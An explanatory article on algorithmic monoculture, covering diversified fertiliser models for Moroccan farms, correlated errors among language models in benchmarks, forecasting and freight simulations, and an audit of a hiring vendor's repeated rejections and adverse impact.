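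Separate answers can also contain the same mistake. The AIEP teams used many of the same kinds of source, such as manuals from international and national research institutes, and one technology company, Gooey.ai, worked on two of the five chatbots. Collis and colleagues found that the teams wasted effort collecting and checking the same documents separately, and they recommend a common library that any service could use. This would probably improve the advice, especially for crops that no single team can afford to cover, but an error in one manual could then reach the users of every service. A correction would reach them just as quickly, but somebody would first have to notice the error, and farmers who compared two chatbots would find that the answers agreed.

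## Spreading Moroccan farms over several fertiliser models

To reduce the risk of sending every farm the same mistake, an agency could give different farms different models, although some farms would then get a less accurate one. In the October 2026 paper that introduced the common-error share ρ, Belgaid studied when this is worth doing for fertiliser advice to Moroccan cereal farms.

### Nine copies of one official source

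Fertimap is a free official source of fertiliser advice in Morocco. OCP, the country's phosphate and fertiliser company, built it with the agriculture ministry and several research institutes. It draws on a soil map covering more than 8.7 million hectares, according to *The scientific ecosystem*, a page from the Moroccan farm-advice programme Al Moutmir. A user picks a location, a crop and a target yield, and Fertimap returns doses of nitrogen, phosphate and potash.

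Belgaid, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on the Turba Fertilizer Machine Learning Stack in Morocco*, describe collecting Fertimap's advice for 44,096 sites and training nine kinds of model to reproduce it. The models' inputs are a site's longitude and latitude and its soil's acidity, organic matter, phosphorus and potassium. The models cover rainfed barley, rainfed and irrigated wheat, and maize grown for grain or for silage (fermented animal feed). The researchers trained each model on 80% of the sites and tested it on the rest.

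For wheat and barley, the best models came within 0.04 to 0.07 kg per hectare of Fertimap's doses on average. For maize, they were off by 0.4 to 0.5 kg. The data covered 43,825 sites for wheat and barley but only 271 for maize, so the maize tests used about 54 sites.

### The loss function

Let r be a model's error risk, the share of the variation in Fertimap's doses that the model fails to reproduce, and let q be the share of farms that use that model. Each farm's private loss is half its squared error, so the average private loss is ½Σqr, where Σ sums over all the models.

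The coupling penalty comes on top of this, and is λ/2 times the square of the average error across all farms. Farms with the same model share its common error, which makes up a fraction ρ of its risk. A model used by half the farms contributes half of its common error to the average, and halving an error cuts its variance to a quarter. The shares therefore enter the penalty squared. If different models' common errors are independent and there are many farms, the total loss is

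L = ½Σqr + ½λρΣq²r.

(The full formula has another term for errors specific to single farms, which becomes negligible as the number of farms grows. The factor of a half is a convention that the earlier version of this formula left out.)

If all models are equally accurate, the loss becomes ½r(1 + λρΣq²). The sum of squared shares, Σq², is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. It is 1 when everyone uses one model and ⅓ when farms are split evenly among three. The effective number of corn types in 1970 was one divided by the same kind of sum. An even split is best because it minimises Σq² and no farm gives up any accuracy.

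### Two models

Suppose the better of two models has a risk of 0.10 and the other 0.12, with ρ = 0.25 and λ = 20. If every farm uses the better model, the private loss is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.25, for a total of 0.30. Choosing these values of ρ and λ therefore means assuming that the shared damage is five times the farms' private losses.

Moving a small share x of farms to the second model raises the private loss by x(0.12 − 0.10)/2 and lowers the penalty by about xλρ × 0.10. The move pays if

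λ > (r₂ − r₁)/(2ρr₁) = 0.02/0.05 = 0.4.

With λ = 20 the agency should go much further. The best share for the second model is

(2λρr₁ − (r₂ − r₁)) / (2λρ(r₁ + r₂)) = 0.98/2.2, or about 45%.

| Farms on the second model | Private loss | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| 10% | 0.051 | 0.206 | 0.257 |
| 25% | 0.053 | 0.159 | 0.212 |
| 45% | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.191 |
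| 100% | 0.060 | 0.300 | 0.360 |

At the best share, the average private risk is about 9% higher than if every farm used the better model. Moving a quarter of the farms achieves about four-fifths of the possible saving, so the agency doesn't need to know the best share precisely.

### Results for five crops

Belgaid applied the same values of ρ and λ to 10,000 farms and the three most accurate models for each crop, and capped the rise in average private risk at 10%.

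| Crop | Second model's risk relative to the best | λ above which spreading pays | Farms kept on the best model | Fall in modelled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigated wheat | 2.2 times | 2.34 | 91.7% | 10.89% |
| Rainfed barley | 2.1 times | 2.22 | 91.0% | 11.25% |
| Rainfed wheat | 2.0 times | 2.08 | 90.4% | 12.04% |
| Grain maize | 1.6 times | 1.12 | 82.1% | 21.34% |
| Silage maize | 1.2 times | 0.35 | 57.0% | 41.53% |

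The loss fell by 19.41% on average. It fell most for silage maize because the second model was almost as good as the first, though with about 54 test sites, the similarity could be due to chance. Without the 10% limit, the loss would have fallen by 28 to 47%. Splitting the farms evenly among the three models also reduced the loss for every crop, but raised the average private risk by 23 to 99%.

Belgaid assumed the values of ρ and λ, because neither can be determined from the models' test scores. Spreading the farms reduced the loss in 69% of 600 combinations of crops, parameter values and limits. Belgaid warns against reading this as a probability, since the share depends on which values were included. In one-eighth of the combinations λ was zero, so spreading could not help.

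The percentages also don't show how large the loss is, because multiplying every model's risk by a thousand would leave them unchanged. For wheat and barley, the loss that fell by 11 or 12% came from doses that were typically wrong by less than a tenth of a kilogram per hectare. Hardly any farmer could spread fertiliser accurately enough to notice an error that small. Belgaid's results show how the trade-off works, but they are not evidence that Moroccan farms would gain from it.

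### When the models make the same mistakes

All of these gains are calculated on the assumption that different models' common errors are independent. When Belgaid set the correlation between them to 0.5, the gains fell to between 1 and 16%, and at 0.95 or more they almost disappeared. In the two-model example, spreading farms over both models has no benefit once the correlation is above about 0.91, however large λ is, because the second model then has nearly the same common error as the first and is less accurate.

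The real correlation is probably very high, because all nine models copy Fertimap. Belgaid counts only the differences between a model's doses and Fertimap's, so Fertimap's own mistakes don't appear in the loss. Suppose Fertimap's nitrogen dose is typically 20 kg away from the best one, and each copy is within 0.2 kg of Fertimap. The typical squared error is then 400 for Fertimap against the best dose, and at most 0.04 for a copy against Fertimap. A farm's dose will be about 20 kg off in the same direction whichever copy it uses.

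Fertimap seems to make mistakes. Mamassi, Tychon and colleagues tested four kinds of fertiliser advice on wheat at two Moroccan sites in 2021/22 (*Design and evaluation of fertilization rule-based strategy with APSIM-Wheat Model*). Rules that combined a crop simulation with past weather and the current season's rain did better than Fertimap, giving the best profit margins at one site and the smallest losses at the other. Over ten simulated seasons, the advantage was clear mainly in good years.

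Other trials suggest that recommended nitrogen doses in Morocco can be too high. *Optimizing semi-arid wheat production through synergistic water and nitrogen management* (Ben Debbane, Baidani and colleagues, 2026) compared full and half doses at three research stations. The half dose gave a higher average yield at two of them (2.8 tonnes per hectare against 2.6 with drip irrigation, and 1.8 against 1.6 without irrigation). The full dose did better at the third, with 1.7 tonnes against 1.4. Nitrogen had no statistically significant effect on yield across the three stations, so the trials are better evidence that the full dose was often unnecessary than that the half dose is best.

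Training models on harvests instead of official advice would remove the dependence on Fertimap. *Machine Learning-Based Optimization of Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Ennaji, Belgaid and Allali, 2025) does this with Moroccan farm data, and its simulations suggest an average gain of 544 kg per hectare over current practice. But models trained on the same few seasons may all fail in the next one. Belgaid and colleagues report that Moroccan yield models explained about 96% of the variation in randomly chosen test records but only about 17% in a later period, so the unexplained part grew from 4% to 83%. If all the extra error were common to every farm in that period, the common-error share would be about 95%, far above the 25% that Belgaid assumed for doses. Some of the extra error probably varied between farms, which would make the true share lower.

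Rare farms pose a similar problem. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove that several models trained on one dataset can all fail the same group if the dataset happens to include none of its members. Suppose one farm in 1,000 has an unusual soil and the models learn from 1,000 randomly chosen farms. The chance that none of those farms has the unusual soil is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and if that happens, no number of models trained on them will help. Reducing that chance below 1% would take a sample of about 4,600 farms. Retraining a model on the same data with different random choices helps only when those choices caused the mistake.

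### How many farmers follow the advice

Belgaid's calculation also assumes that every farm uses one of the models. El Azhari, El Hamadi and colleagues (*Factors Affecting the Adoption of Recommended Fertilizer Doses by Wheat Farmers*, 2024) surveyed 297 farmers in one Moroccan region and found that distance from markets and poor access to information and credit were among the main barriers to following recommended doses. If only a fifth of farms follow the models, the private loss from the models' errors falls to a fifth, but the penalty falls to a twenty-fifth because it depends on the square of the average error. A λ of 20 then has the effect of a λ of 4. Spreading would still be worthwhile in the two-model example, but it might not be in a place with weak coupling.

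The penalty also treats too much and too little fertiliser as equally harmful to the region. Ben Debbane and colleagues cite an estimate that Moroccan fertiliser use meets only 30 to 50% of what crops need. Where most farmers use too little, a shared error towards higher doses might do much less damage than in a valley whose rivers already have too much nitrogen.

### Who gets the less accurate model

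The 10% limit applies only to the average across farms. For rainfed barley, about 9% of farms would get a model with 2.1 times the risk of the best one, while the other 91% would face no extra risk. Belgaid also assumes that each model is equally accurate on every farm, so the calculation leaves out minority contexts. In practice the second model might be much worse on a rare soil, and an agency that assigned it there would add pooling error to the extra risk.

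A farm that gets the worse model can still be better off. In the two-model example, if the penalty falls equally on all farms, a farm on the second model loses 0.06 + 0.136, or about 0.20, compared with 0.30 when everyone uses the better model. But a farm whose land drains away from the shared river may gain nothing from the lower penalty and would just get worse advice.

Even farms that benefit have a reason to switch back. A farm that moves to the better model reduces its own loss by 0.01 and barely changes the regional average, so if farms are free to choose, they will all move to it and each will lose 0.30. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes the same conflict between private and collective interests among employers choosing how to rank job candidates. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that in a general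 version of that hiring model, free choice makes the outcome at most twice as bad as the best possible one.

That limit does not apply to the farms. With ten independent models of almost equal accuracy and λρ = 5, the loss is proportional to 1 + 5 = 6 if every farm uses the marginally best model and to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 if farms are spread evenly across the models, a fourfold difference. An employer who looks where others don't may find a good candidate they missed, but a farmer gains no similar advantage from using a different fertiliser model.

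An agency could make the arrangement fairer by choosing the farms at random, or by rotating them so that each gets the worse barley model about one season in eleven. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. They doubt that this settles much in hiring, where some candidates are more qualified than others. Broome's view fits farmers better, since they have equal claims to accurate advice.

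If different models do best in different places, the agency may be able to spread farms over several models without giving any farm worse advice. In *Fertilizer recommendations for maize production in Ghana*, Asamoah, Heuvelink and colleagues tested four ways of setting doses at 14 sites. A machine-learning model gave the highest average yields at seven, a method based on soil science did best at several others, and older dose-response rules did best at the rest. Using the best method for each place would also provide some diversity, although some methods may have done best at a site by chance.

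### Averaging the models' answers

Belgaid assigns one model to each farm, but an agency could also send every farm the average of several models' doses. In the two-model example, if all the errors are independent, an equal average has a risk of (0.10 + 0.12)/4 = 0.055, about half the better model's. The table compares the options, and its last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' common errors and between their farm-specific errors.

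| Policy | Average farm's risk | Worst-served farm's risk | Total loss | Total loss if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model for all | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 45% of farms on the second model | 0.109 | 0.120 | 0.191 | 0.259 |
| Average of both for all | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.165 | 0.247 |

Averaging does better in both cases, and no farm gets worse advice for the sake of the others. When the correlation between the models' errors is above about 0.82, the equal average is worse than the better model alone, though never by more than 10%. Averaging also takes little extra work here, because the Moroccan models all use the same six facts about a site and one program can run several of them.

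One advantage of spreading farms over separate models is that the agency can learn from it. Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to monoculture may be that it explores too little. If everybody uses what looks best today, nobody finds out whether an alternative is better. An agency could send the average to most farms, assign single models at random to the rest, and record the harvests. That would show which model works best on real fields and, over several seasons, how correlated the models' errors are. For estimating that correlation, the number of seasons matters more than the number of farms, because each season gives only one observation of the error all the farms share.

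## Shared errors among language models

Spreading farms over several fertiliser models helps only if the models make different mistakes. The same is true of asking a second chatbot in case the first is wrong. The leading chatbots come from rival companies, but they could still share a hidden component, as rival companies' corn hybrids did in 1970. Researchers who compared the errors of hundreds of language models found a great deal of overlap, but they disagree about how much of it comes from what the models have in common.

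### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) draws on two public leaderboards, each of which ranks models by their answers to a shared set of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's HELM supplied the answers of 71 models to 14,042. Two good models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

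HELM's questions have four options, so two models that both answer wrongly would choose the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. On average, they did so 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the chance rate was 12.7% and the average was 42.3%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

The two results are similar once chance agreement is removed. Suppose a common cause leads both models to the same wrong answer in a fraction c of their joint errors, and each picks a wrong answer at random in the rest. For HELM, c + (1 − c)/3 = 0.60, so c is 0.40. For Hugging Face, c is about 0.34.

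Models from the same company give the same wrong answer somewhat more often, but so do accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimate that on HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. This share rises by 2 percentage points if the models come from the same company, and by 13.5 points if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the same rise in accuracy adds 5 points, slightly less than sharing a company (6.6) or a basic design (7.6). Goel and colleagues, in a study of more than 130 models reported by The Decoder, also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

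A buyer cannot always guess which models tend to make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and the researchers rated a quarter of the combinations by hand. The models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This is weaker evidence, because an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models' ratings, the correlation would be 0.5 even if the models' own errors were unrelated.

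### Why rival models err alike

The big developers all train their models on large parts of the same public internet. A mistake that is widespread there will probably reach all of them, and a subject that few people write about will be a weak point for all of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of AI forecasts, adds two other likely causes. Nearly all these models use the same basic design, the transformer, and developers adjust them in similar ways, by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. OpenTrain, a site that summarises research papers, also mentions distillation, which means training one model on another's output. This can copy the other model's mistakes even if the developer never sees the data behind them.

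Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, partly because developers rarely disclose their training data. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI system that mark work against a written standard, and found that they made many of the same errors, even when they came from different vendors. The paper could not separate the causes either. Shared training may explain the overlap, but so may a habit of reading the standard too literally, a reluctance to give top marks, conventions that the standard left out, or disagreement among the human raters. The last two would make any set of judges appear to share errors, however they were built.

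### How hard questions produce agreement

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that judging whether models agree "too much" requires first choosing a baseline, meaning the agreement expected from models that err independently. Nikhil Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study, so this is partly a researcher challenging their own earlier work.

A simple baseline uses only the two models' accuracies, p₁ and p₂. Under this baseline, both models are right or both are wrong on a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the questions, which is 58% if each is right 70% of the time. The baseline does not account for some questions being harder than others.

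Suppose two models answer 1,000 four-option questions, and their mistakes on any given question are independent. Each model has a 95% chance of getting an easy question right and a 45% chance on a hard one. Each hard question has one wrong option that attracts 75% of the wrong answers.

| | Questions | Chance of a right answer | Both models wrong | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 500 | 95% | 1 | 0 |
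| Hard questions | 500 | 45% | 151 | 90 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 70% | 152 | 90 |
| Simple baseline | 1,000 | 70% | 90 | 30 |

When the models get the same question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time, which is close to the HELM average and three times the rate the baseline predicts. Question difficulty and tempting wrong options account for all of this.

Jo and colleagues estimated question difficulty from the leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and uses these to predict each model's chance of answering correctly. They then checked whether the models' departures from these predictions were still correlated. On HELM, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

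But this method can attribute too much of the models' agreement to question difficulty, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If ten models were copies of each other, they would all get each question right or all get it wrong. The method would classify every question as very easy or very hard and find no remaining correlation. Similarly, when Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated even though they probably share designs and data. The correlation appeared once they added other companies' models, whose answers showed that some of the apparently hard questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement.

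The HELM data therefore can't show whether the models have a common weakness or merely face the same hard questions. The Hugging Face data are more informative because they include open models from many contributors. Those models fell into two clusters, which reflected who had built them more than what they were good at, such as mathematics or reading. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the similarity on Hugging Face is real.

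Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, a public copy of the HELM results, includes a question about a state's rules for new political candidates that none of the 71 models got right. The question may be very hard, all 71 models may have learned the same misconception, or the official answer may be wrong. Wrong official answers could also help explain why accurate models seem to make the same errors, since a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, and accurate models give the true answer most often. If 3% of the official answers were wrong, they could account for nearly a third of the errors of a model that scores 90%, but under a tenth of the errors of one that scores 60%.

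Whether to count shared errors on hard questions as correlated error depends on the purpose of the measurement. A developer who wants to know whether more varied training would help needs to separate errors caused by hard questions from those caused by shared weaknesses. Someone who wants a second opinion gains little in either case, because the second model is likely to repeat the mistake.

### Many models judging one person

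If all models made the same mistakes, a person wrongly turned down by one bank's model would be turned down by every other bank's model too. Some researchers worry about the opposite, which they call model multiplicity. Equally accurate models may disagree about the same person, so the decision depends on which model the bank uses.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested both ideas on 50 language models, using four versions of the prompt and six prediction tasks, and found some support for each. The models resembled each other, but people were rarely shut out with no recourse. Rewording the prompt for a single model also produced some variety in its answers. That is cheaper than paying a second provider, but a model whose verdict changes with the wording is probably close to guessing.

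Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. Even when each firm picked its model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That is far more than the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked applicants at random, but far less than the 75% expected if they had perfect judgement and all chose the same quarter. The result most relevant to choosing a provider is that, compared with picking from all the companies' models, exclusion was much higher when every firm used the same model, but only slightly higher when firms used different models from one company.

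How alike models' errors look also depends on the answers the models are allowed to give. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) asked models to identify the better-qualified candidate. When they could decline to choose, their errors matched less often than the one-third expected by chance. When they had to choose, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched on over 75% of their joint errors, compared with 50% expected by chance. The second figure covers only the strongest models, so the comparison isn't exact, but an employer who forces a choice may be hiding cases that a person should decide.

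### Forecasters who could ask a chatbot

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict events. The outcomes were already known. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.77, and leaving out the 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed this. With that correlation, averaging three models is worth only about as much as having 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro says 1.3.)

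Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when they misjudge the odds independently, because every error contains the same outcome. If two forecasters each answer 50% on coin tosses, give or take independent slips of about 15 points, both are far too low whenever the event happens and far too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.92. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from other research on different questions. Better evidence of shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

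Spiro then tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. On 179 questions that were open before and after its launch, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards those the models would have given. They also moved towards the truth, and after adjusting for that, Spiro found no significant shift towards the models' forecasts.

The result is weak evidence that people are resisting the models' influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when probably few forecasters regularly asked chatbots and the models Spiro tested had not yet come out. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled. Their community forecast had about half the average squared error of the best model, although people could revise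 their forecasts as news came in.

Before ChatGPT, the community tended to overestimate the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from human writing. Five subjects are too few to establish this, but if Spiro is right, a chatbot is a poor check on opinions that its user formed by reading the sources it was trained on.

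### Fifty shippers and one favourite carrier

Agreement among models can cause trouble even when they are right, if they all choose the same limited resource. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 shippers each used an AI agent to hire one of 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. The agents ran on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each agent received the companies' prices, customer ratings and daily capacities, and ranked its top three. If all three were full, the load did not go out that day.

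On the first day, an average of 79% of the first choices made by agents using OpenAI's model went to three companies. In one run, 37 of the 50 agents chose the same company. When the researchers kept the set of companies fixed, the models from all three vendors had the same favourite. In the market that Ezaki and colleagues describe in most detail, that favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable companies with an established record, so it was a sensible choice for any one shipper.

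By the end of the month the top three companies' share had fallen to 42%, still above the 18% expected if the agents had chosen at random. Full companies turned loads away, which gave work to other companies, including new ones with no ratings. Crowded companies also raised their prices, which sped up this shift but increased the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit. In August 2007, by contrast, price changes spread losses from fund to fund, and trading agents would face that kind of market. The simulated freight market also had 30% more capacity than it needed, so shippers could usually find another truck.

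Dividing the shippers almost equally among the three vendors' models reduced the final share only from 46% to 41%, a difference that could be chance because the mixed market had only five runs. Showing agents how much capacity each company had left reduced the share to 29% and doubled the shippers' gains. The share also depended on the vendor. When agents could see all 20 companies, it was 51% with Google's model but at most 31% with Anthropic's, so a market that used only Anthropic's model was less crowded than one that used all three.

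### Training models to fail differently

Developers could also try to make models err in different cases. In their work on robustness to monoculture, Cohen and colleagues study the chance that all k models fail the same person. If each model trains on its own independent data and has probability q of failing that person, all k fail with probability qᵏ. With q = 10%, three such models all fail one time in 1,000, while three copies of a single model all fail one time in ten.

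Training three models independently takes three times as much data as training one. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can give the same protection against joint failure with much less data. Reducing the chance of joint failure to γ requires an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ), so each further tenfold reduction needs about as much additional data as the last.

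A developer with a fixed amount of data can split it in two and train a model on each half. When some rule of the kind being learned fits the data perfectly, the guaranteed limit on the chance that both models fail a randomly chosen person is lower than the limit for one model trained on all the data. But splitting the data doesn't help a group that is missing from it altogether.

Cohen and colleagues also show that retraining on the same data can work if the training method is stable. Suppose the method's answer for any given person changes with probability at most r when it gets a new sample but makes the same random choices. Then, for at least a fraction 1 − √r of possible datasets, the chance that all k retrained models fail that person is at most (2q + √r)ᵏ. With q = 10% and r = 0.01%, the chance that three models all fail the person is under 1% for at least 99% of datasets. Stable methods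 need much more data, so they recommend splitting the data unless a developer needs stability for other reasons.

Either approach would be hard to apply to general chatbots because their developers already train them on much of the public internet, and there may be no independent body of text of similar size.

### What a second provider is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine leading models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with those of 100 people per pair. Together, the nine models were worth about two independent votes. In the formula for averaging errors, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between models. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.3 independent ones.

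A second model is still useful, mainly when it disagrees with the first. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, the second would give a different answer on 93% of the questions the first got wrong. If instead both are wrong on 10% of all questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the second gives a different answer on only 70% of the first model's errors. When the two agree, they are right 92% of the time, compared with 80% for one model alone. But a user who assumed independent errors would expect 98%, and would put the risk of a shared mistake at 2% instead of 8%.

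Using one model to mark another's answers has similar problems. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each provider as a judge. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked some of their right answers wrong. Some judges overrated models from their own company even more, so a judge from another provider is a sensible choice. Kim and colleagues also recommend checking each judge's marks against known answers.

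Changing provider helps most with faults that one company introduces, such as a bad update or an error in its document library. It helps much less with mistakes that are common on the internet, or with subjects that few people write about, which include many minority contexts. Three chatbots asked about weeds in sesame may all draw on the same few pages. A local technician is likely to be a better check than a third chatbot, because the technician's mistakes have different causes.

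## One vendor's screening advice to many employers

The résumé experiment with language models was a simulation, and employers rarely let outsiders see how their screening software treats applicants. But pymetrics, a company that sold hiring algorithms to large employers, gave independent researchers its records from December 2018 to December 2022. They cover about 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) used these records to check whether the vendor's advice disadvantaged particular racial groups and whether it repeatedly rejected the same people.

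### From games to recommendations

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics used to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and trust. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job from those of random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

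On average, the models turned down 42% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count this as rejection because the average position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for recruiters to read. The researchers did not see whom the employers hired.

Pymetrics had 555 models, and only 42 of them served more than one company. But the models relied on much the same games, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache would be judged on the same poor results by every pymetrics client they applied to in that time, so even different models would share the error.

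### A gap hidden by the total

American regulators look for possible discrimination with the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a hiring procedure has adverse impact on a group if it selects members of that group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier found no such gap in their company's recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues also found none when they combined all the applications. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90.

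They then tested each position separately, because the rule is meant for individual jobs. About 10.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people and 14.74% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions as often as the most-recommended group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have passed.

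Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain how a total can hide this. Suppose equal numbers of Black and white people apply, with half of each group applying for each kind of job. The vendor recommends 70% of Black and 60% of white applicants for the warehouse jobs, but 35% and 55% for the finance jobs. Overall it recommends 52.5% of Black and 57.5% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.91, although the ratio in finance is 0.64.

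The extent of adverse impact is uncertain, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures are too low. They also adjusted for false alarms from testing hundreds of positions. Without that adjustment, the shares of positions with adverse impact would be 17.6% for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants.

Pooling error is a plausible cause of the adverse impact, but adverse impact alone does not establish it, because nobody measured how well the applicants would have done the jobs. A model trained on current staff favours applicants who play the games as those staff do, which could count against groups that are rare among the staff. The company tried to remove gaps between groups when it built its models, but they appeared anyway, perhaps because the applicants differed from the people in its database.

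### Rejected everywhere

About 84% of people in the data applied only once. Among those who applied for four positions, the models rejected about 10% from all four, compared with the 3% expected if each application had an independent 42% chance of rejection. Among those who applied for ten, the models rejected 4% from all ten, compared with about one in 6,000 under the same assumption. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline based on each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed figures exceeded it for every number of applications. But only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it covers nearly 36,000 people.

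The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which others sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every firm ignored was about as large as it would be if the firms had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive result of screening by a single provider.

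The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experiment's invented applicants were designed to be about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in quality, so employers who judge them independently will still often reject the same weak ones. Suppose one applicant in three is weak, and each employer independently rejects 75% of weak applicants and 25% of strong ones. The overall rejection rate is 42%, as at pymetrics, but about 11% of applicants to four employers would be rejected by all of them, as would about 2% of applicants to ten. Differences between applicants could therefore explain most of the excess at four applications and perhaps half of it at ten. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality.

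The reused game results are a better reason to suspect the vendor. A direct test would be to have some applicants play again before their next application and count how often the recommendation changes.

The researchers also ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of the models, and even the least successful got 52 recommendations. Because real applicants don't apply for every job, the researchers then simulated applicants choosing at random among positions connected, through shared applicants, to those they had actually applied for. These applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

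### Two firms and three candidates

Shared screening can also leave employers with worse staff, even when the algorithm is better than their own judgement and nothing unexpected happens. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using a model in which two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its ranking. Each firm can use its own private ranking or a shared one that is identical for both firms.

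Suppose candidate A is worth 10 to either firm, B is worth 4 and C is worth nothing. Each firm's interviewers always see that C is unsuitable, but they cannot tell A from B and put either one first at random. The shared ranking always puts A first, but orders B and C at random. A firm hiring alone would get 10 from the shared ranking and an average of 7 from its interviewers, so the shared ranking is clearly better. With two firms, a firm's average gain depends on what both do:

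| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 7 | 5.5 |
| The shared ranking | 8 | 6 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, so both use it and get 6 each. The firm that chooses first hires A, but the ranking is no help once A is gone, so the other firm hires B only half the time, for a total of 12. If both had relied on their interviewers, one would have hired A and the other B, for a total of 14.

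The general theorem assumes that private and shared rankings differ only in accuracy. Under two conditions, for any private accuracy there is a more accurate shared ranking that both firms will choose, although they would hire better people without it. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm's ranking was less accurate.

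These conditions are reasonable but do not always hold. In one standard model of ranking, it makes no difference whether the second firm copies the first or judges independently. In another, with 15 candidates, copying can be better. The harm also disappears if the shared ranking is accurate enough, and where it occurs it may be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4% in one case with three candidates, and about 0.2% in another with three firms and four candidates. The 14% loss in the example above is larger because the two kinds of ranking have different strengths.

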